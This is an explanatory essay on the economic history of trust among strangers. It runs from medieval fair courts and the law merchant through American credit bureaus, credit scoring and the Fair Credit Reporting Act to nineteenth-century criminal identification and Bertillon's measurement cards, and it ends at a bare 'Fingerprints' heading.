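| Value today of a coin next round (*δ*) | Value of a clean record | Awards that work | Can the judge extort bribes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 72 | 16 to 57.6 | no |
| 0.80 | 32 | 16 to 25.6 | no |
| 0.75 | 24 | 16 to 19.2 | yes |
| 0.70 | 18.7 | none | the court has already failed |

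When the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody complains or pays damages. Traders pay only the fee, which takes 2 of every 10 coins. This assumes a judge who always finds out what happened. The merchants in Hajikhameneh and Rubin's experiment had no such judge and could not tell theft from bad luck.

### Keeping the judge honest

A judge who can ruin a trader by reporting an unpaid judgment might demand money not to do so. Milgrom and colleagues assume that the judge would carry out this threat and ask whether the trader should pay.

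The traders in the example all expect that anyone who pays a bribe once will face a new demand every round, large enough to take everything he could gain. A trader who pays therefore has no reason to stay honest. He might as well cheat his next partner and ignore the judgment, which leaves him 30 − 2 = 28 coins, less the bribe. If he refuses to pay, he loses this round's trade but can go on trading honestly afterwards, which is worth 72 coins, so he refuses even a tiny bribe. The judge knows this and doesn't threaten him, because a threat would only lose the judge a fee.

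In the paper's notation, traders refuse to pay a bribe when *α* − *Q* ≤ (1 − *Q*)*δ* / (1 − *δ*). A clean record has to be worth at least *α* − 1 to deter cheating. To deter extortion, it has to be worth more by one round's profit after the fee. In the example, this raises the required value from 20 coins to 28, so the court in the third row of the table works only if the judge is honest. Milgrom and colleagues give three sets of sample figures for which their court deters cheating, and none meets the condition on bribes. In the most extreme set, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade and the fee for asking the judge takes a third of the profit. A clean record is then worth 6, but it would have to be worth 6.67 to deter extortion.

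A harder case remains unsolved, in which a trader with an unpaid judgment pays the judge to hide it, cheats his next partner, and shares the proceeds with the judge. Both would gain, and the victim would not know that the judge had lied.

### Who judged at the fairs

Milgrom and colleagues offered the model as a simplified picture of the "law merchant", the commercial law that, in their account, European traders developed for themselves before any state could enforce contracts across borders. They drew partly on the Champagne fairs. They conceded that nobody there had to consult a judge before a deal, but argued that the authorities controlled entry, so a merchant could assume that anyone he met inside had paid any court judgments against him.

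Edwards and Ogilvie found no private judges in the records. The count of Champagne, who governed almost independently of the French king until 1285, ran four levels of courts. At each fair his officer, the *prévôt*, heard cases in a temporary wooden lodge, first documented in 1176. The count had also appointed fair-wardens by 1174. They sat throughout every fair by the 1220s at the latest, and by the 1260s they could fine, confiscate and imprison. Town and church courts competed for the same business. A priory had jurisdiction over the first week of the autumn fair at Provins, and it customarily sat until midnight on the last day to get through its cases.

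Milgrom and colleagues' model does not fit the Champagne fairs because its judge cannot force anyone to do anything, whereas the wardens could lock up a debtor who was still in Champagne. The word "private" matters less, since Milgrom and colleagues allowed that a local lord might appoint the judges. In Masten and Prufer's (2014) model, courts and community sanctions tend to support different kinds of deals, and a court can support a wider range of trade when community sanctions are added. That model seems closer to what merchants found at Troyes.

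It was harder to collect from a debtor who had gone home. From about 1260 the wardens wrote to the authorities of the town where he was, asking them to make him pay. After at least three letters, the wardens could ban that town's merchants from the fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie found only two mentions of such a ban from before 1260, and neither concerned an ordinary merchant's debt. One secured a loan to the countess of Flanders, and the other was a threat against Piacenza, whose citizens had kidnapped and robbed merchants on their way to the fairs. So the fairs flourished for eighty years without this sanction for ordinary merchants' debts.

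Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that absconding debtors were nevertheless the exception because nowhere else offered such profitable trade, and a man who returned without having paid would face the courts. This is the model's condition for paying a judgment, that the debt must be less than the value of the future trade a merchant keeps by paying. Two of Greif's sternest critics thus accept that part of the reasoning, though only as a possible explanation, and they cite no merchant who explained his own conduct this way. There is no comparable evidence for the model's query before each trade.

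The premise that partners never meet again is doubtful too. By the mid-thirteenth century, Italian firms kept agents and even houses in the fair towns. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, cites a document of 1277 supposedly signed by "all" the merchants of Ypres at the Champagne fairs. It has only eleven names, although Ypres was one of the most important Flemish towns in the trade. A group that small could share much of its news by talking.

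Milgrom and colleagues proved that one fact about each trader can be enough to keep strangers honest if the fee is low, the judge is accurate and the traders expect to keep trading. They did not show that any medieval fair worked this way.

The fairs' history after 1285 bears on the judge's honesty. Because the fairs made them rich, the counts had protected visitors of every nation. Philip IV of France, who took over the county that year, had a war to pay for. His officials extorted money from Italian merchants in 1291 and several times afterwards, and in January 1297 they arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. Taxes from the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 by about 1310. Historians have also blamed the decline on the growth of Italian cloth-making and the opening of sea routes between Italy and Flanders. Edwards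 and Ogilvie reply that the key changes in Italian cloth-making came only in the 1320s, too late to explain the decline, and that moving goods by sea cost more than carrying them overland. A ruler who needs money urgently has little reason to protect future fees, and a wider choice of courts did not help the Flemings when the king himself was taking their goods.

### Was there one merchant law?

Milgrom and colleagues also repeated a common claim, that by the end of the eleventh century the law merchant governed most European commerce under a uniform set of standards. Kadens, a legal historian, calls this a construct. The phrase *lex mercatoria* appeared in the late thirteenth century and only in England, where it meant a quicker procedure and easier rules of proof in certain courts. Both local people and foreigners used those courts. The idea of a single law shared by merchants everywhere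 came later, mostly from seventeenth-century English writers arguing about which courts should hear commercial cases.

Broadly similar rules differed in detail. Under most maritime codes, a merchant owed freight after a shipwreck only on the salvaged goods. Lübeck's law had one rule that set the charge at half the freight and another that set it at the full amount. The court in Danzig once awarded half for a wreck within sight of the harbour and the full amount for one further out, but some sixty years later it awarded half for a ship lost hundreds of miles away.

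Kadens accepts that some customs travelled widely, such as selling by sample or sealing a bargain with a drink. She also points to merchants who judged one another. The Flemish guilds required their members at English fairs to take internal disputes to a judge they had elected, which suggests they preferred their own town's law to any shared one. According to Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, the argument has gone on for at least 120 years, and archival work has so far produced virtually no evidence of a universal customary law. Dyble adds that critics have mostly attacked an unusually strong version of the idea, in which merchants were independent of territorial rulers. A milder version, in which merchants' habits gradually supplied principles to many local laws, is more plausible, but it describes a slow process rather than a legal system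 anyone could have consulted.

The model does not need a uniform law, because one judge with one list can apply whatever rules he likes. Uniformity would matter if fairs shared judgments, since a court in Bruges could hardly refuse a man over a judgment from Troyes if the two courts disagreed about what counts as cheating. Milgrom and colleagues admitted that they could not explain how news of dishonesty in one place reached another. They did see that if it failed to, a merchant could cheat at a small fair and go back to Champagne with his rights intact, which would give the largest fair an advantage over its rivals.

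Towns and guilds also protected buyers without keeping records of people. They inspected goods and stamped or tagged those that passed, and sellers could not legally offer cloth without the mark. A buyer who trusted the mark had less need to know the seller.

### Answering for a townsman's debts

*The Birth of Impersonal Exchange* (Greif, 2006) describes the community responsibility system, which let a merchant deal with a stranger without knowing his past, expecting to meet him again, or being able to warn others about him. The merchant needed to know only which town the stranger came from. If a Florentine left London without paying a Londoner, the Londoner could complain to his own town's court, which would ask the court in Florence to make the man pay. If Florence did nothing, London would seize the goods of any Florentine it could find. Town courts tended to favour their own citizens,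 but this threat to their own goods gave the merchants of Florence a reason to want a fair hearing for the foreigner.

The tithing had applied the same principle to crime. At English fairs, a creditor could sometimes rely on that principle, and sometimes on the goods a stranger had brought with him. The abbot of Ramsey held the fair court at St Ives, in Huntingdonshire, under a charter of 1110. In a 1287 case in the Ames Foundation's *A Glimpse at the Local Courts* (2018), Gilbert Ribaud complained of William Russell and Walter Clerk of Haddenham. Ribaud pledged his faith that he would pursue the case. The defendants' pledge was feathers, so goods could stand in for neighbours who would vouch for a man. *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair* argues that St Ives drew litigants by combining the threat to their reputations with powers of compulsion, and that the court relied on what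 the community knew instead of sending officials to gather facts.

The Statute of Westminster of 1275 had already forbidden every town, market and fair to seize the goods of an outsider from elsewhere in the realm for a debt unless he was the debtor or had stood surety. Parliament would hardly have needed this rule if towns had not been seizing goods for other people's debts. Merchants from overseas could still lose their goods in this way.

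A dispute of 1299–1300 shows how the threat worked and why historians argue about it. A merchant of Prato claimed that a Florentine in London owed 1,600 livres from the Champagne fairs, and the fair-wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest him. The mayor heard the Florentine's account and concluded that he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban the merchants of London from the fairs, but not the Florentines, although the alleged debtor was a Florentine.

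Edwards and Ogilvie take this as evidence against Greif, who used Champagne as a leading example of his system. The wardens were punishing a court for refusing to act, rather than a community for a member's unpaid debt, and they did so as the French king's officials, subject to appeal. Greif had claimed that the fair authorities left visitors to the laws of their own communities. But the merchants' consuls who might have applied those laws appeared only from the 1240s, and most groups, including the Flemings, never had consuls with such powers. Greif's critics have a much stronger case on Champagne. They do not deny that innocent merchants faced losses over other people's debts, and a Londoner with cloth at Provins would have seen little difference between action against his town's court and action against his town.

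The threat was also slow. London put the wardens off for seven years over one debt, and in 1296–8 Florence replied that it was too busy to deal with another debt. Creditors still paid the wardens to write, so they must have expected the letters to work some of the time.

Greif, in *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, dates the move towards individual responsibility to the late thirteenth century. He argues that collective responsibility contributed to its own decline, because the trade it encouraged made towns larger, more numerous and more mixed. Part of the difficulty is that reprisals become more frequent as a town grows. If one merchant in a hundred defaults each year, a town with 20 merchants abroad faces a reprisal about every five years, and a town with 500 faces five a year. The richest merchants have the most goods in foreign ports, so they lose the most from defaults by men they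 may never have met. A reckless borrower knows that others will pay for him. In a large town it is also harder to check whether a stranger is a citizen, so a debtor from elsewhere can claim to be one and leave the town to answer for his debt.

Milgrom and colleagues reasoned that when a state can seize a debtor's property or jail him, traders no longer have to pay for checks on one another, and that this saving grew as trade did. State enforcement helps a creditor less when the debtor has nothing left to seize. Before shipping goods on credit, a merchant still had to find out what a man in a distant town owned and whether he usually paid.

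## Credit bureaus

American wholesalers in the 1830s had the same problem on a larger scale. Once or twice a year, shopkeepers from as far away as Missouri and Arkansas came to New York and other eastern cities, bought stock on credit, and paid months later, after selling it at home. Weinberg (2018), in *Know Everything That Can Be Known About Everybody*, cites an 1858 estimate that more than 150,000 village and country stores each owed city suppliers $14,500 on average, about $2.2 billion in total, or more than half of the country's GDP.

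A wholesaler could ask a new customer for letters of recommendation, but the customer chose who wrote them. Some large firms sent out investigators, which was slow and expensive. In 1841 Lewis Tappan, a New York textile merchant and abolitionist whose business had failed in the financial panic of 1837, opened the Mercantile Agency. It was the first successful large credit bureau, a firm that collects reports on borrowers and sells them to lenders.

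### Tappan's ledgers

Tappan recruited people who already knew the shopkeepers. Most were local lawyers, and others were sheriffs, postmasters, merchants and bank employees. They worked for nothing, but Tappan promised the lawyers that they could represent eastern creditors who sued debtors in their area. The agency's correspondents, who included a young Illinois lawyer named Abraham Lincoln, numbered more than 300 by 1844 and over 10,000 by the early 1870s.

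This bargain encouraged a lawyer to send reports but gave him less reason to warn subscribers about bad risks. He earned fees when somebody nearby failed to pay, so a generous report on a bad risk could bring him work. Tappan's main protection was presumably that he could drop a correspondent whose reports misled subscribers.

The correspondents' reports resembled village talk. The agency wanted to know about a man's character, his capacity for business and his capital, which included property he could draw on through his family. One correspondent in 1844 called his subject honest but inattentive to business, and wrote that he "is a 'Singer' which takes up too much of his time". Others passed on rumours. When correspondents had no hard facts, the agency urged them to send impressions.

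Unlike gossip, a credit file could follow a man who moved. In 1855 a correspondent described Robert L. Brown, a Virginia planter, as rich, deep in debt and slow to pay, but still able to pay what he owed. Soon afterwards Brown went bankrupt owing $50,000. He moved to Lynchburg, where his wife taught at a girls' school, and the agency kept adding to his entry. The agency boasted that credit reporting made men take their real character with them when they travelled.

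Keeping track of people was harder than the boast implied. Clerks wrote the reports by hand in volumes arranged by place, but the same man might turn up in another town with new partners and a different firm name, so they drew pointing fingers in the margins to link his entries. Coverage was also uneven. According to *God and Dun & Bradstreet, 1841–1851* (Wyatt-Brown, 1966), the ledgers contain few entries on southern firms from before 1845, when agents toured the South. The agency lost business there because of Tappan's campaign against slavery.

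Only subscribers could consult the files, and at first they had to have entries read to them. A merchant or his confidential clerk came to the office and handed in a ticket with a shopkeeper's name. An employee read the entry from behind a raised desk, tilted so that the caller could not see the page. This kept subscribers from passing copies to people who had not paid and reduced the risk of a libel suit. The shopkeeper could not check his own entry.

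The agency had 133 subscribers by August 1841. Bunk's *Rate the Room*, an excerpt from a book on the history of credit ratings, reprints an advertisement inviting merchants to bring a list of their recent bad debts and find out how the agency had described those debtors when they bought the goods. This was a clever but incomplete test, because a merchant learned whether the agency had spotted his bad customers but not how many good customers it would have told him to turn away.

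### From paragraphs to codes

Subscribers wanted something quicker than a reading. In 1857 a rival, the Bradstreet Company, published a book that replaced each paragraph with a code. The Mercantile Agency objected that a subscriber could not know what a bare rating was based on, but it was losing customers and published its own book, of 519 pages, in 1859. The book graded each business on an eight-step scale that started at "credit unlimited".

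A single scale could not distinguish a rich rogue from an honest man with little money, so in 1864 the agency began to rate "pecuniary strength" and "general credit" separately. But head office told branch managers to keep the two marks close together, which undid much of the benefit. In 1882 the agency introduced a formula that combined them into one grade. By 1890 the book had 1,180,000 entries, up from 120,000 in 1864.

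Nobody seems to have checked at the time whether the ratings predicted anything. Weinberg describes a preliminary modern study that compared the 1877 ratings of 247 Chicago dry goods retailers with what happened to them over the next seven years. It found no significant relationship between either rating and failure, but it did find one for ledger notes that a firm was slow to pay and for notes that it had refused to give the agency a financial statement. Only 16 firms failed, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the ratings, though it did detect the relationship with slow payment.

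The agency had little of that information because merchants would not share their customers' payment histories with Tappan or with one another.

### Why rivals tell each other about their customers

A merchant who knows which customers pay their debts gives up an advantage over his competitors if he shares that knowledge, yet modern credit bureaus depend on lenders sharing it. The economist Daniel Klein's *Promise Keeping in the Great Society* (1992) partly explains this change. It models credit reporting as a precise, formalised kind of gossip that lets strangers have reputations, and argues that such a system is hard to start without gossip in small communities to build on. Tappan's history fits this well, since he collected what neighbours already knew when lenders would not talk.

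*Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) examines when lenders would choose to share information about borrowers. In its model, each bank knows the borrowers in its own town but nothing about people who arrive from elsewhere. This causes adverse selection, in which an interest rate high enough to cover the losses on risky borrowers drives away safe ones.

Suppose 100 newcomers each ask for a loan of $100. Seventy are safe and repay 95 per cent of the time, while thirty are risky and repay 60 per cent of the time. The bank must get back an average of $105 per loan to cover its costs. If it cannot tell the two groups apart, it must ask everyone for 105 / 0.845, or about $124, because the average newcomer repays 84.5 per cent of the time. If it can see their records, it can ask the safe borrowers for only $111. It would have to ask the risky ones for $175, and in this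 example they will not agree to more than $150. Whether records increase or reduce the number of loans depends on how much a safe borrower is willing to pay.

| Most a safe borrower will repay | Without shared records | With shared records |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | safe borrowers drop out, and then no loan covers its cost | 70 loans, 5% default |
| $130 | 100 loans, 15.5% default | 70 loans, 5% default |

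In the first case, sharing creates lending. In the second, it cuts off 30 people who used to get loans, 18 of whom would have repaid. Pagano and Jappelli therefore predict that sharing increases lending when adverse selection is severe enough to drive safe borrowers out of the market, and that its effect is otherwise uncertain.

A bank still has to weigh this against the loss of its private knowledge. In a much simpler version of the problem than theirs, a bank serves a town of *N* people, of whom a share *m* are newcomers. If it keeps its records to itself, it lends only to people it knows and earns *r* on each. If it joins a bureau at a cost of *F*, it can lend to everyone, but competition reduces its profit per customer to *s*. Joining pays when

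*m* > 1 − *s*/*r* + *F*/(*rN*).

With *r* = 10, *s* = 8, *F* = 400 and a town of 1,000 people, newcomers must make up more than 24 per cent of the town for the bank to gain from joining. In a town of 10,000 the threshold is 20.4 per cent, because the bank spreads the cost of joining over more loans. Cheaper record-keeping also lowers the threshold. If the bureau also let new banks enter the town, and this pushed the profit per customer down to 5, the threshold in the smaller town would rise to 54 per cent.

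According to Pagano and Jappelli, lenders are more likely to share borrowers' records when borrowers move often, when the market is large and when information technology improves. Lenders are less likely to share them when they fear new competitors. Pagano and Jappelli add that borrowers must differ from one another, because if every newcomer were safe, a bank would not need anybody's records.

Some evidence supports the point about mobility. *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing* (Jappelli and Pagano, 2005), a later survey, found more credit reports per person in countries where people move house often, including the United States, Canada, Australia and Sweden. These countries are also rich and have large credit markets, which could explain part of the pattern.

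Each lender would still prefer to read the others' records and hide its own. Bureaus therefore work by reciprocity, giving access only to lenders that supply accurate and timely data, and fining or expelling those that do not. Milgrom, North and Weingast's judge similarly heard complaints only from traders who had paid for a check. Where private bureaus had not formed, governments often set up public credit registers. Central banks usually run these, and lenders must supply them with data. About half the countries in a World Bank survey had a public register by the end of the twentieth century.

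The effects of a credit bureau also depend on what information lenders share. If only one bank knows that a customer is reliable, it can overcharge him, and a customer who expects this has less reason to keep a good record. Sharing information on his reliability limits the overcharging. Reporting defaults lets every lender punish a defaulter, and reporting total debts stops a borrower from taking loans from several lenders who each think they are the only one. But a fuller file can deter default less than a bare list of defaults would, because a borrower whose file also shows he is a good customer has less to fear from one reported default.

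### Consumer files and scores

Butchers and department stores ran tabs for households and had the same worries as Tappan's subscribers. According to Bunk's *How Credit Reporting Agencies Got Their Power*, they copied the idea of credit reporting from the commercial agencies. *The Good Consumer*, Lauer's history of consumer credit reporting in the United States, describes how the work became a profession during the first half of the twentieth century. American bureaus continued to report marriages, promotions and arrests until the 1970s, when they narrowed their files to verifiable credit information.

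Three firms, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, now dominate the American market. Together they receive 4.5 billion pieces of information a month, according to Weinberg. Lenders report the balance on each account and whether the customer paid on time. The bureaus add some public records, such as bankruptcies, and a list of lenders who have recently asked for the file. None of this requires knowing the borrower's personal habits.

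A credit score uses this file to estimate how likely the person is to fall seriously behind on a debt, usually within the next two years. To build one, statisticians take the old files of many borrowers, check who later defaulted, and work out how much each item raised or lowered the odds of repaying. They then convert those effects into points that a clerk or a computer can add up.

In this invented scorecard, 600 points means that 30 people repay for each one who defaults, and every 20 points doubles the odds.

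| Item in the file | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 600 | 600 |
| Missed a payment in the past year? | no: +20 | yes: −40 |
| Card balances close to the limit? | no: +20 | yes: −20 |
| Age of oldest account | under 1 year: −10 | over 10 years: +10 |
| Score | 630 | 550 |
| Odds of repaying | 85 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| Chance of default | 1.2% | 15.9% |

The best-known American score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850, and its maker publishes rough weights. Payment history counts for 35 per cent, the amounts owed for 30, the length of the credit history for 15, and new applications and the mix of account types for 10 each. Income and savings do not count. Of Tappan's three headings, capital has almost disappeared, and character now mostly means having paid on time. The Chicago ledgers suggest that a payment record is a better guide than a lawyer's impression, but the score leaves out why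 someone missed a payment, so a lender cannot use it to tell a reckless borrower from one who was in hospital.

### Whether files make people pay

Lenders might do better with a bureau because they avoid bad borrowers, or because borrowers behave better when they know that others will hear about a default. A laboratory experiment can isolate the second effect. Brown and Zehnder (2006), in *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment*, set up an experimental credit market in which no court could make anyone repay. They ran it with and without a credit registry, both when a borrower and a lender could choose to deal with each other repeatedly and when they could not.

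When repeat dealing was impossible and there was no registry, the market collapsed because lenders correctly expected borrowers to keep the money. With the registry, borrowers repaid much more often and lenders lent more. When the same pair could keep dealing with each other, lending worked well even without a registry. A borrower repaid to keep his lender, much as a Shasta County rancher stayed on good terms with his neighbour. Adding a registry then had a negligible effect on repayment, but it led to fewer long-term relationships and made it harder for lenders to profit from the ones they had.

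The experiment could only test the incentive to repay. Its registry never mixed up two borrowers or left anyone out.

The introduction of a credit bureau into Guatemala's microfinance market provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. Many borrowers there belonged to "solidarity groups", whose members were liable for each other's loans, much as the members of a tithing had been liable for each other's crimes. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on poverty, the share of delinquent payments fell by 6 percentage points immediately after the bureau was introduced. The average group shrank from 4.3 members to 2.7, and the share of women fell.

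The smaller groups suggest that either the lender used the files to remove risky members or the groups did so themselves. Either way, some of the improvement probably came from changing who could borrow rather than from borrowers trying harder. The researchers also trained some groups in how the bureau worked, and these groups took 27 per cent more loans from other lenders than the comparison groups did, because borrowers who knew about the bureau could benefit from a good record. *Adverse Selection, Moral Hazard, and Credit Information Systems* (2007), which combines a theoretical model with natural and field experiments, identifies a third effect that works against the other two. Lenders who trust the records make larger loans, and larger loans default more often. The paper found that the benefits outweighed this effect.

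Telling people about the record can itself change what they do. *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting* (Liao, Martin and colleagues, 2019) reports two field experiments in which individual borrowers were warned that a public registry would learn how they repaid. The warnings reduced default rates by 3.7 to 7 percentage points and raised loan take-up by 4.1 percentage points. Tappan's secrecy protected him from libel suits, but it must also have weakened this effect.

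Sharing can also help people whom lenders consider risky. *Information Sharing, Access to Finance, Loan Contract Design, and the Labor Market*, by Beck, Behr and de Freitas Oliveira, examines a change in the loan size above which Brazil's public registry collected data. After the change, risky firms that entered the registry for the first time borrowed more, mostly from banks they had not used before, and safer firms paid lower interest rates. Risky borrowers had the opposite result in the invented example above, because the bank could offer them only one price that they would accept.

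### The wrong person's file

All of this depends on the bureau attaching each payment to the right person. Tappan's correspondents knew the people they wrote about, but a modern bureau receives only a line of data from a lender. Its software compares the name, address, date of birth and Social Security number with existing files and picks the best match. Lenders mistype numbers and customers move or change their names, so requiring a perfect match would split one person's accounts among several files, while accepting looser matches risks combining two people's accounts in one file.

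A name and a date of birth are weaker evidence of identity than they seem. If 40,000 adults share a name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days, each of them has on average almost two namesakes born on the same day.

TransUnion sold lenders a service that checked customers against a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers by first and last name only. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because he had the same name as someone on the list. Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people whom TransUnion had wrongly flagged as possible matches.

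Ordinary errors are more common. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 people reviewed their reports from the three national bureaus. About one in four found a mistake that could affect a score, and about one in twenty had a correction large enough to put them in a better category for a car loan. The bureaus have changed their procedures since then, but one in twenty would still amount to millions of people.

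Some people have no credit file. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, estimated that 26 million American adults had no record with a national bureau. In 2025 it cut that estimate by about half and put the figure for 2020 at about 7 million. Many more people have too little recent history for a score. Lenders can't tell someone who has always paid cash from someone who has just arrived in the country. Fraudsters exploit this gap by selling people with bad records a new identifying number to use on loan applications, so that they can start a clean file.

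An error in a credit record does more harm when the record is also used for decisions other than lending. Insurers in most American states use credit histories to set premiums, and landlords and some employers check credit reports when choosing tenants or employees. Klein and Richner's *In Defense of the Credit Bureau*, written while Congress was considering tighter rules in the early 1990s, mentions that a House subcommittee had heard hundreds of stories from people who said they had lost a job or been refused credit because of a bureau's mistake. These were complaints, not proven cases. Even an accurate record can mislead employers, because statisticians build credit scores to predict missed loan payments, not job performance. Someone who loses a job may also fall behind on debts, which can then make it harder to find another job.

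### The right to see the file

In the nineteenth century, a shopkeeper who thought that a credit agency had slandered him could sue, but this rarely helped much. According to Madison (1974), in *The Evolution of Commercial Credit Reporting Agencies in Nineteenth-Century America*, courts came to protect agencies' confidential reports to subscribers from such suits, but not their printed reference books. The shopkeeper therefore had the weakest remedy against the reports he was least likely to see. Several state legislatures considered stricter laws, and the Mercantile Agency lobbied against them.

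Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970. According to *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2021), an encyclopaedia article, the Act's main principles are that nobody should make decisions about people from secret databases, that people should be able to see and challenge their records, and that entries should expire after a reasonable time.

Suppose a lender turns a woman down because her file includes a loan she never took out. The Act now requires the lender to tell her that it relied on a credit report and which bureau supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute the loan. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything it finds is wrong or cannot verify. If she and the bureau still disagree, she can add a short statement to her file. The Act also limits who may request a file and for what purpose, and an employer needs her written permission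 to see it.

Most bad entries must disappear after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. This weakens the punishment, but if a borrower values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, losing access to credit for seven years still hurts him about 52 per cent as much as losing it for ever. In return, someone who defaulted because of illness or a lost job eventually gets another chance, like the wrongly accused agents in Harbord's account of the Maghribis, who could pay compensation.

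The investigation is probably the weakest part. A bureau usually passes the dispute to the lender that supplied the entry, so the party that made the mistake often checks it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress made things worse by displacing the common-law remedies people could have used against bureaus, which might have pushed the industry towards better service. But those remedies had done little for shopkeepers whose reports were confidential. Suing under the Act has limits too. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people in Ramirez's case could claim damages for the false alerts in their files, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to any outside business.

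The Act also requires bureaus, including firms that check the backgrounds of tenants and job applicants, to follow reasonable procedures to assure the greatest possible accuracy. In 2016, according to EPIC's *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) and the Privacy of Your Credit Report*, a federal appeals court found that LexisNexis had negligently sold background reports that gave innocent people other people's criminal convictions. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, argued that following industry standards was no excuse if the reports were still wrong. A false conviction can do more damage than a false debt, and police forces had been looking since the nineteenth century for a more reliable way than names to match convictions to people.

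## Criminal records and the identification of strangers

Unlike borrowers with a good credit history, repeat offenders don't want their records found. Courts in the nineteenth century punished them more harshly than first offenders, so, as the art historians Ellenbogen and Langmead point out, they had a great incentive to lie about who they were. For much of the century they could hide their convictions by giving a false name, because the state could not contradict them. A criminal record was useful only if officials could link it to the right person, and governments took most of a century to make that link reliable.

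### Names, birthplaces and faces

In a medieval village, "John, the miller's son" was enough to identify a man. Most English families had hereditary surnames by about 1400, and from 1538 parish clergy had to record every baptism, marriage and burial. Civil registers, which the state kept for people of every religion, began in France in 1792 and in England and Wales in 1837. In 1794 France forbade its citizens to use any name except the one on their birth certificate. Governments wanted registers mainly to settle inheritances, collect taxes and find conscripts.

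A register could prove that a Jean Martin had been born in Lyon in 1850, but not that the man in the dock was that Jean Martin. Branding had been a crude solution, since a court could see from a mark on the shoulder that someone had been punished before. France abolished branding in 1832.

In 1850 France began to organise its criminal records by birthplace, in a system called the *casier judiciaire*, or judicial record. After each conviction, the trial court sent a slip to the court of the district where the offender was born, and a clerk there filed it under his name. A prosecutor anywhere in France could get a man's whole history by writing to one office, however often the man had moved. This made it harder to escape a bad name by leaving town. But the system relied on the offender to give his real name and birthplace. Claims of a Paris birth became especially hard to check after May 1871,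 when fires during the fall of the Commune, the city's revolutionary government, destroyed both sets of the city's older birth registers.

Britain set up a national register of convicted people under the Habitual Criminals Act of 1869, and an Act of 1871 added photographs. The register was of little use against someone who gave a new name, although clerks noted scars and tattoos. London detectives therefore visited the prison where suspects awaited trial to look for faces they knew, which led to mistakes. In 1896 a retired policeman swore that Adolf Beck, a Norwegian accused of swindling women, was the John Smith he had arrested in 1877. Beck went to prison for years, although the old prison file described Smith as circumcised and Beck was not.

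### Bertillon's cards

The Paris police also had photographs, but according to The Public Domain Review's *Alphonse Bertillon’s Synoptic Table of Physiognomic Traits (ca. 1909)*, they had to sift through a disorganised mass of portraits and hope to spot the right one. Alphonse Bertillon, a records clerk there, saw that a portrait could confirm an identity that somebody already suspected but was little help in finding one. Searching was hard because 60,000 faces cannot be put in alphabetical order.

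Bertillon proposed measuring parts of the body that hardly change in adult life and filing each person's card by the results, since measurements can be put in order. The measurements only had to lead the clerk to the right drawer, not prove who someone was. There he could compare the photographs and scars on a few cards. In the foreword to his manual, *Identification anthropométrique*, Bertillon called classification the essential mechanism of the whole system.

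He began with the length and breadth of the head and the lengths of the left middle finger and left foot. He divided each measurement into small, medium and large, with a third of the population in each class. This gave 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 headings, which clerks then subdivided by other measurements and by seven classes of eye colour. The table shows how much this could narrow a search through the 60,000 sets of measurements Paris had by the end of 1887, if the cards were spread evenly.

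| What the clerk uses | Headings | Cards left to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 60,000 |
| Head length, head breadth, middle finger, foot | 81 | 741 |
| … and height | 243 | 247 |
| … and arm span | 729 | 82 |
| … and forearm | 2,187 | 27 |
| … and eye colour | 15,309 | 4 |

The Paris police adopted the system in 1883. By the early 1890s, the city's courts were sentencing 100 to 150 people a day to more than a few days in prison, and the police held each of them for twenty-four hours. About half were repeat offenders, many of whom gave their real names, and clerks checked those names against a second set of cards filed alphabetically. Officials measured and photographed the rest, which took seven or eight minutes per person. In the afternoon they copied the cards for Lyon and Marseille and searched the drawers for the cards of anyone they suspected of lying.

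Bertillon identified 241 repeat offenders in 1884, according to the National Library of Medicine, and about 5,000 within ten years of the first trial, according to Smarthistory, an art history website. Francis Galton, the English statistician, visited the office and was impressed. He read its figures for 1890 as showing that measurement had exposed 562 prisoners under false names, and that the police had caught only four others by other means. That comparison slightly overstates the system's success, because nobody could count the prisoners whom neither method caught. Smarthistory also reports a dramatic fall in pickpocketing in Paris, and Belgian police forces adopted the system quickly because the pickpockets had moved there.

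### Why the drawers filled unevenly

The table assumes that knowing one measurement gives no information about the next. Galton doubted this, because a tall man usually has long arms and long fingers. He sorted 500 people measured at his London laboratory by head length, head breadth, arm span, sitting height and middle finger, with three classes for each. This gave 243 headings, so an even spread would have put about two people under each. Instead, 83 headings were empty and one held 24 people, who all had long heads, long arms, long fingers and tall bodies.

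One can work out how much this matters from Galton's counts. If people were equally likely to fall under any of the 243 headings, each person would share a heading with about two others on average. In Galton's sample the average was 5.4, so the 243 headings narrowed a search only as much as about 93 equally likely ones would. In a file of 60,000, a clerk would have had to look through some 650 cards instead of 247. Bertillon's own choice of measurements may have done somewhat better, because he relied most on head size, which is only weakly related to other body measurements.

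Measurement errors caused more trouble. Suppose a clerk in India, where the police used a similar system with 243 pigeon-holes, received a card giving a head length of 18.4 centimetres. The officer might have been off by two millimetres, so the true length could be anywhere from 18.2 to 18.6. If the border between medium and long fell in that range, the clerk had to search under both. One doubtful measurement meant searching two pigeon-holes, two meant four, and three meant eight. *Classification and Uses of Finger Prints* (Henry, 1913) reports that 500 searches in 1898 required clerks to open 4,623 pigeon-holes, more than nine per search.

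### Fingerprints

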